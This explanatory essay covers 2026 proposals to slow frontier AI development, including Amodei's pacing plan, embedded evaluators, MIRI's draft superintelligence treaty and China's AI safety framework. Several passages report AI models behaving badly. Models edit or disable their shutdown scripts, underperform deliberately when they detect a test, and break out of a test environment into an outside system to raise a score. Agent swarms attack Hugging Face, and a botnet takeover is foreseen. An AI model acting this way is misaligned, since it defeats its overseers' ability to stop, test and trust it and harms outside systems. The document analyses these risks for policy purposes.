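*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement released on 28 July 2026, lists 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, and Clark put the number at about 1,337. The first 1,134 included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They said that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet.

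Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. They also did not specify what the tools would be or how dangerous AI would have to become before anyone used them. The statement doesn't mention extinction, though Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

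The request was general enough for rivals to sign easily. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### September: Amodei's three steps

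Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow down the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents could do together.

Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. That is below the $1 trillion that Carlsmith used to define a high-impact failure, but Amodei expected the damage to grow as AI became more powerful. He offered this as a worry rather than a calculation, and it depends on the next agents being about as misaligned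 as the ones in July.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so using them to study alignment would have been like using bacteria to study human psychology. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can learn more from them. He believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

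His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. Governments help where the law gets in the way.
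3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require them at other companies. Training and technical progress would continue under the three steps, which set no numerical threshold for when progress is too fast. The evaluators' job is to check and report, not to halt development.

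On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The waiting period is a milder, temporary version of Howard's rule. The government could also block the training or internal use of a dangerous model, which would close one of the main gaps in Amodei's June proposal for mandatory testing.

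### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Amodei's case depends heavily on recursive self-improvement. According to Anthropic's June figures, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

But writing code is only part of research. If coding used to take up a share *s* of research time and is now eight times as fast, research as a whole is 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/8) times as fast. If that share was 57%, research is twice as fast, and even instant coding would make it only about 2.3 times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results.

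METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled by the autumn is therefore compatible with much larger gains in coding. But METR cautioned that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

A public test called PostTrainBench measures something closer to research by having an AI system improve a model that anyone can download through further training. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports that the best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026 and 44.7% in August. The last score came from Locus, a research system built around Claude Opus 5, which scored 34.1% without Locus. Given more computing power, Locus trained models that together beat the version of one small model released by its human developers. This is good evidence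 that AI can do some real AI research, though improving a small model on set tests is much easier than deciding what to try next at the frontier.

An intelligence explosion also requires the gains to compound. Suppose research speed is proportional to *I*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *I* is the total amount of research done so far and *r* measures how strongly past research speeds up future research. Each doubling of *I* then takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go as follows:

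| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

When *r* is 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months, although in practice shortages of chips or electricity would slow them down before then. We can't tell which row we are in from one doubling of speed at one company.

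The Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies internet policy, doesn't expect an intelligence explosion. It cites its own research challenging the claim that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. It also notes that humans still exist three years after the 2023 letter calling for a pause, that unemployment is only 4.3%, and that Anthropic acknowledges recursive self-improvement is not inevitable.

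The group is right that faster research won't necessarily produce an all-powerful machine. But unemployment is a poor measure, because AI could transform research at a few companies long before it affected jobs across the economy. The past three years are also weak evidence, since models did little AI research for most of that time. Pacing could be useful even without an explosion, if AI keeps improving faster than safety work can keep up.

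### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if only the United States slows down, because Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap. Nolan describes a similar worry about pausing.

If the United States slows AI development alone, it can gain only as much time as its lead over China before it falls behind. Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *f* of their normal pace, while Chinese companies carry on as before. The lead shrinks by 1 − *f* months every month, so it lasts *L*/(1 − *f*) months, by which time American AI is *L* months behind where it would have been. An eight-month lead would last 16 months at half speed and eight months if American companies stopped completely, but the United States would gain eight months either way. To gain the extra year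 or two that Amodei wants without falling behind, it would need a lead that long or a way to slow China too.

Amodei's answer is to negotiate with China while keeping export controls on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei supports three bills in Congress to restrain China and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Chinese companies may also learn from American models and research. If so, an American slowdown would slow them somewhat, and the American lead would last longer than calculated.

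Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts this is enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research, but go as slowly as it could without losing. The drawback is that each month of pause during negotiations shortens the American lead by a month.

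The Internet Governance Project thinks no such agreement would hold. Governments wouldn't trust one another or want rivals inspecting their technology, and nobody could force a large country to comply even if inspectors caught it cheating. The lack of enforcement is a serious problem, but nobody could force the United States or the Soviet Union to keep their arms control treaties either. Each side had some reason to comply because the other could go back to building weapons. Lifland's threat to resume AI development would work similarly if the United States noticed the cheating in time.

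### Does competition law forbid it?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can probably share a method for protecting their models from theft without much legal trouble, but agreeing to improve their products more slowly looks more like a cartel. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) explains that Amodei's plan might therefore need waivers from the US government.

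Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued those companies and SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow down. They want triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements and do not claim the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat the discussion of a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the plan was legally risky.

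The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The government's response, reported in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, suggests that it sees the request as a way to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller takes a middle position in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate suggests, with varying degrees of legal protection.

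If Miller is right, the lack of a waiver is a weak reason for companies not to share safety research, but a stronger reason not to agree privately on a speed limit. A law requiring every company to wait 60 days would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with each other.

### Are the companies serving themselves?

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion days before its June post. That timing adds to the suspicion that the company's warnings are partly marketing.

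Another suspicion is that a slowdown would protect whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a newsletter about the article, he adds that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay the share sale.

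These motives are good reasons not to let the companies write the rules, but they don't make the danger less real. Some of the warnings are also hard to dismiss as marketing. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Joe Benton, who had left one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition". Both criticised Anthropic as well as its rivals.

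Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy good practices that help a competitor attract the best recruits. He admits that this works best when Anthropic leads, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Whether the safety gains justify the faster race depends on how far other companies adopt Anthropic's safety practices, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate.

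### Would the extra time do any good?

Lifland's group has modelled how much time the proposals would gain. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has agreed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it kept this up throughout a period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks for the automation of AI research and four weeks for white-collar work. All of these are median results with wide uncertainty.

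The first delay is about as long as the wait itself, probably because researchers are using AI tools that are a few weeks or months out of date. The second is longer because slower research delays new tools, which slows research further.

Anthropic is also delaying a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks. Other research is continuing, so in Lifland's model this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

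The value of a real delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. In Gan's example of a regulator, research halves the risk every 2.9 months, so two more months would remove about 38% of the remaining risk. If each halving took three years, two months would remove only about 4%. Lifland's guess is closer to the second case, since he doesn't think researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them. Amodei's guess is more optimistic.

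### What has happened since September

The proposal to embed independent evaluators in AI companies has made the most progress. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

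Six METR employees work at Anthropic, using company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require them to remove some sensitive details. Anthropic used this power heavily in METR's November assessment, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. This is a dilemma, because the best evidence that AI is accelerating research may also show rivals how to do the same.

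In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and notes that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

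The size of the penalty would matter a lot. If secretly breaking an agreed limit is worth $10 billion to a company and evaluators have a 50% chance of catching it, a fine would have to exceed $20 billion to make cheating unprofitable. Giving evaluators better access would raise the chance of catching a company, but without a penalty the company would risk only its reputation.

Altman promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI as well. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police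 yourselves."

Companies in democracies are talking to each other, but Anthropic's rivals don't share the limits it set for itself, a 14-day trial and a delayed training run. Global coordination has gone less far. The White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help both countries respond to an accident, but it doesn't restrict what either of them builds. Some advocates want a treaty with such restrictions.

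## The draft treaty to prohibit superintelligence

Four members of MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It would halt, rather than just slow, nearly all progress in general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, while researchers learn how to build superintelligence that wouldn't kill everyone. MIRI had earlier put a preliminary version online with the material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of Congress had been asking for concrete proposals.

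### The Statement on Superintelligence

A few weeks before the draft came out, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, released a much shorter demand. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates it to 22 October. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports doing so. It doesn't specify who would judge whether these conditions are met.

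The unusual mix of signatories included Hinton and Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The Future of Life Institute reported in its newsletter that nearly 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The count later passed 71,000.

The institute also published a poll. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took this to mean that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because someone can want more rules and still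 want the technology soon.

The best-known critic was Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He debated Tegmark in November 2025 in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball argued that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition would probably cover useful, harmless systems, such as one that solves the open problems of mathematics. He also argued that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it, so a ban would leave that work to one approved group, perhaps a cartel of governments, which he considers dangerous too.

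Tegmark replied that the law wouldn't need to define superintelligence. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe enough, as drug companies do. His example was thalidomide, which he blamed for more than 100,000 birth defects in the United States. That is wrong. American regulators refused to approve the drug, and most of its victims were in other countries, which makes his case for regulation stronger. Ball answered that AI is much more general than a drug, so its regulator would have very broad powers. He said industries that feared competition from AI would try to use those powers, for instance by demanding a rule against job losses.

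Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, describes Ball's objection to it and Tegmark's defence of it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball wrote that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. The "until proven safe" part worried him because he couldn't see how research would continue. Tegmark pointed out that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a petition, but a government would need the definitions to act on it.

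### What the treaty would ban, watch and leave alone

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that before training a model, so the actual rules use training compute:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, training is banned.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, anyone can train a model without asking.

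The treaty caps further training of an existing model at a lower level, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. It treats any unauthorised run above these limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

The ceiling is far below the compute used to train frontier models. California's law on frontier AI starts at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times higher. Even gpt-oss-120B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or five times the ceiling. By contrast, a hobbyist's model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on 100 billion word fragments, would take about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, at about six operations per parameter for each fragment. Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips could do that in about ten and a half hours.

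| Activity | Training compute (FLOP) | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training the hobbyist's model | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Left alone |
| Modest further training of gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Watched |
| Extensive further training of gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned |
| Training a new model the size of gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| Using gpt-oss-120B as it is | None | Allowed |

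The developer of a monitored training run must submit its code, data and an estimate of the compute. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must each approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods from an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. That body can also make exceptions for applications such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

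The draft treaty would let existing models stay in use, partly because people have already downloaded many of them. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. The drafters thought this was acceptable because, as of August 2025, just running those models didn't seem likely to bring superintelligence much closer. Their reasoning is harder to believe after METR's estimate that AI accounted for most of Anthropic's speed-up in the autumn of 2026. A treaty signed now would probably have to restrict what people do with the strongest existing models, which the drafters acknowledge would require much more invasive monitoring.

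### How inspectors would check

Verification means checking that the other side is keeping to the limits. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so the treaty controls chips instead. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to a registered building, and countries outside the treaty would normally get none.

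The owner of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it and keep it in a building open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect a well-funded university lab but very few individuals. At realistic speeds, a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Big data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters would have to move them and could then use them over the internet.

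Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Satellites can spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s by its size, heat and power lines. For smaller clusters, governments would rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to find and register everything, but the estimate in its appendix is two years for finding the clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

Then inspectors would have to work out what the chips are doing. Training a model requires chips to exchange much more data than running one does, so connecting them with slow cables would make training impractical but still allow models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and check the operator's records. If a company claimed that its chips had been answering customers' questions, inspectors could rerun some of those questions and see whether the results matched.

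Some of the tools for this don't exist yet. Ideally, inspectors could monitor chips remotely, and the chips would report their own use in a way their owners couldn't fake. The draft cites an estimate that developing chips secure enough to withstand a government's attempts to cheat would take two to five years. Fitting the technology to existing chips might take another year or two. Nobody has a reliable way to tell dangerous uses of a model from ordinary ones either. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), written by one of the treaty's four drafters, acknowledges this difficulty.

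Until those tools are ready, the treaty relies on inspectors who are always on site. If they can't tell what a cluster is doing, its owner has to switch it off. The rule makes sense for a government that fears extinction, but it could shut down a lot of useful AI in the first few years.

### The limits on research

Because compute limits weaken as algorithms improve, the treaty also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

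To enforce this, governments would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to watch. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a handful of them working on a new idea with ordinary computers would be very hard to detect. The main precedent is a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. No court has settled whether that law is constitutional.

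### Enforcement and the end of the ban

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. Other countries could join the treaty and perhaps, later, the council.

If the United States suspected China of hiding a data centre, China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation wasn't convincing, the United States could ask for a surprise inspection, which would have to begin within 24 hours of approval by the treaty's council. But China sits on the council and could veto an inspection of its own territory. This makes the procedure weaker than the one the drafters modelled it on, from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it.

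If the veto stands, the United States can still use its own spies and satellites and impose sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty allows any member to sabotage or bomb the facility, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards.

The treaty has no end date. A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but it first has to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. The articles contain no test for lifting the ban. A shorter 2026 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests several possible conditions:

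- Alignment researchers have succeeded for years at solving the problems they set themselves.
- Experts agree on which methods would work for superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A single project, monitored by the whole world, does the building.

The first two make the Statement's demand for scientific consensus more specific, though people could still argue for years about whether the world had met them. Since both countries must agree to any amendment, either one could keep the ban in place after the other thought the danger had passed. That could do great harm if Bostrom is right about how many people a delay might kill.

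### Comparison with the START I treaty

The draft borrows from many arms control agreements. One of the closest is START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, so each had to retire more than 4,000 warheads. The two sides told each other where their weapons were, carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years, and shared the data that missiles transmitted during tests. The AI treaty similarly sets a limit below what countries already have, requires a register of chips, and calls for records of what the chips do.

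The comparison with nuclear arms control shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspections, but it is flawed in several ways. An inspector can see whether a silo contains a missile, but can't easily tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is answering emails or training a banned model. Private companies own most AI chips and use them to serve customers every day, whereas governments owned the missiles. People also expect to get rich from AI, which nobody expected from having more warheads.

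The AI treaty could also tolerate less cheating than the nuclear treaty. If the Soviet Union had hidden 50 warheads, the United States would still have had thousands to deter an attack. The AI treaty is based on the premise that one hidden project could kill everyone, so its inspectors would have to catch every serious violation.

### More efficient training

The drafters cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. If that continues, in just over four years it would take only 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train a model as capable as one trained at the treaty's ceiling today. Sixteen chips could do that training in a week without being monitored.

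The treaty lets its technical body lower the limits, but this would soon become impractical. To keep up, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about two after two years and to a fifth of a chip after four, roughly the power of a good gaming computer. The drafters don't want governments to monitor home computers and doubt that governments could.

So the treaty depends on slowing research into more efficient training. If the restrictions cut efficiency gains from threefold a year to 20% a year, a hundredfold gain would take about 25 years. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training about seven times more efficient, which is nearly two years of normal progress. Another discovery like that could undermine the treaty's limits with little warning.

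Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of policy fragile for a similar reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. The treaty's drafters reply that some attacks, perhaps including engineered diseases, may always be easier to carry out than to stop. Both points can be true, and better defences against disease and hacking would be worth having with or without a treaty, especially if it might fail.

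### The risk of war

The most alarming part of the draft permits bombing data centres, even in countries that never signed it, without requiring proof that those countries want superintelligence. A country could be attacked for training a model no more powerful than some that companies released in 2025.

MIRI argues that the treaty would make war less likely. Even without a treaty, a government might attack a rival it believed was about to build something lethal, and the treaty gives it inspections and sanctions to try first. The treaty also bans attackers from seizing territory or using the danger as an excuse to overthrow a government. Abecassis, another of the drafters, compares the treaty's members to former enemies who form a military alliance against a common threat.

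This argument works better for weak countries than for strong ones. The draft's precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Members promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but China or the United States seems unlikely to keep that promise after an airstrike on its soil.

False alarms are another danger. Suppose one in 100 suspicious sites hides a banned project, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of those sites but also 5% of the others. Only about 15% of the flagged sites would hide a banned project. Inspections could clear most of the rest, which is a strong reason to remove the veto over inspections.

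### The concentration of power

A ban would give governments new powers to watch researchers and control computing. It would also give two countries a veto over a technology that everyone else wants. Ball's worry about a monopoly applies directly to the single global project that the drafters suggest for when the ban ends.

The drafters accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the current path is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Under the treaty, companies would keep their chips, and the world would have time to decide who should control superintelligence before anyone built it.

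That answer is reasonable if the only alternative is an unregulated race. It is weaker against Amodei's proposed rules, which would let a government block dangerous models without tracking every researcher or giving China a veto. Whether those rules would be enough depends on how dangerous superintelligence is and how soon it could arrive.

### Cheating

Countries have broken or avoided similar agreements. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. According to the draft, an estimated 100,000 to one million H100 chips have already been smuggled into China, so a secret project might not need to buy chips that inspectors could trace.

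At the speeds the draft assumes, a secret training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take more than three years on 1,000 H100s, which gives whistleblowers and spies plenty of time to expose it. With 10,000 chips it would take about four months, but a site that large is much easier to find. A cheating government could instead take a powerful model from one of its own companies and train it further. With 1,000 chips, it could pass the treaty's limit on further training in little more than a day.

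To make cheating risky for the people involved, the draft bans retaliation against whistleblowers and offers them and their families asylum abroad. Even a small secret project needs engineers and electricians, and some of them might be afraid enough of what they are building to report it.

A government that shared MIRI's view of superintelligence would have little reason to cheat, because it would expect to die along with everyone else. One that didn't share it might still sign to slow down a rival. The treaty therefore depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe about the danger, and the drafters judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

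## How China's officials, press and scientists treat the risk

A joint slowdown or a treaty wouldn't work without China, and many Americans oppose slowing down alone because they expect Chinese companies to overtake theirs. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several AI experts long insisted China wasn't "AGI-pilled". They meant that its government and companies weren't convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people at most tasks, was coming.

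In 2026, a Chinese standards committee and the Communist Party's theory journal both mentioned risks to human survival, and President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control. How much these statements matter depends a lot on who made them, since a regulator can order a company to change a model but an essayist can only recommend it.

### The safety framework from 2024 to 2026

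TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024. The stated aim of the first version, available in English as SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), was to promote consensus among governments, companies and research institutes. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body and use the second version as a guide to how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI's dangers.

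The third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's official announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China (the main internet regulator) guided the work, and research institutes and companies helped. The framework is therefore closer to government policy than anything a single expert writes.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
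|---|---|---|---|
| How people might lose control | Future AI might gain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | A sudden leap in intelligence might come before AI gains resources, copies itself and seeks power | AI is already improving itself, and may develop in ways that people can't foresee or control |
| Principle about control | None | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | The same principle, which singles out AI agents |
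| Other main concerns | Flaws in models and dangers in their use | Effects on jobs and ethics | Agents and robots |

Over the three versions, the committee has moved from speculating about future AI to describing what AI already does. In 2024, it wrote only that nobody could rule out AI one day competing with humans for control, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it says AI already optimises and improves itself at an accelerating rate. It asks whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can predict and control, and it wants everyone to watch for this.

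The committee also gives examples of misbehaviour by current models. Some edited or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others realised they were in a test and did worse on purpose. One broke out of its test environment and into a real outside system to improve its score. This is almost certainly the attack on Hugging Face, although the committee doesn't name OpenAI. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes it harder for people to operate AI, interrupt it and test it properly.

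These examples are good evidence that models evade controls, but not that they improve themselves. The preface gives no figures for its claim about self-improvement. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic lends the claim some support, but it covers only one American company.

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, is also ambiguous. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of it for AI in the Chinese literature. It can mean that a machine doesn't work as intended, or that people can no longer steer or manage it. A delivery robot that swerves onto the pavement is out of control in the first sense, even if somebody nearby can switch it off. So a Chinese rule against loss of control isn't necessarily about a threat to humanity.

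### Innovation as the first task

One principle of the 2026 framework calls for timely action against risks to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, or human survival and development. But it calls for the same action whether a system threatens someone's consumer rights or human survival. California's law has a similar gap.

The committee calls promoting innovation its "first task", but it also gives development and security equal importance and describes preventing risk as both the starting point and the goal. It wants regulators to be tolerant and to use "sandboxes", in which companies can try out new technology under supervision and have room to make mistakes. That is sensible for a hospital chatbot, whose mistakes are likely to be small enough to learn from, but it would not help with a failure that killed everyone.

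The framework isn't binding either. In CCTV News's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview by the state broadcaster, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. Wen adds that users may trust a company more if it follows the framework. A company that released an agent its staff couldn't reliably stop wouldn't break the law just by ignoring the framework, but a regulator with other powers over the company could use the framework to judge that the agent isn't safe enough.

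A binding law may follow. The Straits Times reports that Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

Two ideas in the framework could become the basis for stricter rules on advanced AI. The committee calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. It also wants to grade risks by a system's purpose, its intelligence and how widely people use it, and to match precautions to the grade. Grading by intelligence resembles the capability thresholds of American companies, but the other two criteria could miss a danger inside a laboratory. A research model that only 50 engineers use might get a low grade for scale, even though Cotra's rogue deployment would begin with that kind of model.

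TC260 also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut China off from chips and software. This could complicate any deal with the United States. Amodei considers the controls a precaution and wants to keep them while negotiating with China.

### Xi's speech and the rules for AI agents

Safety was one of four main points in Xi's speech at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The others were open innovation, exchange between civilisations and better global governance. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* translates his call to "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control". He also wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans.

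The speech wasn't a response to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't yet discovered that its own agents were responsible.

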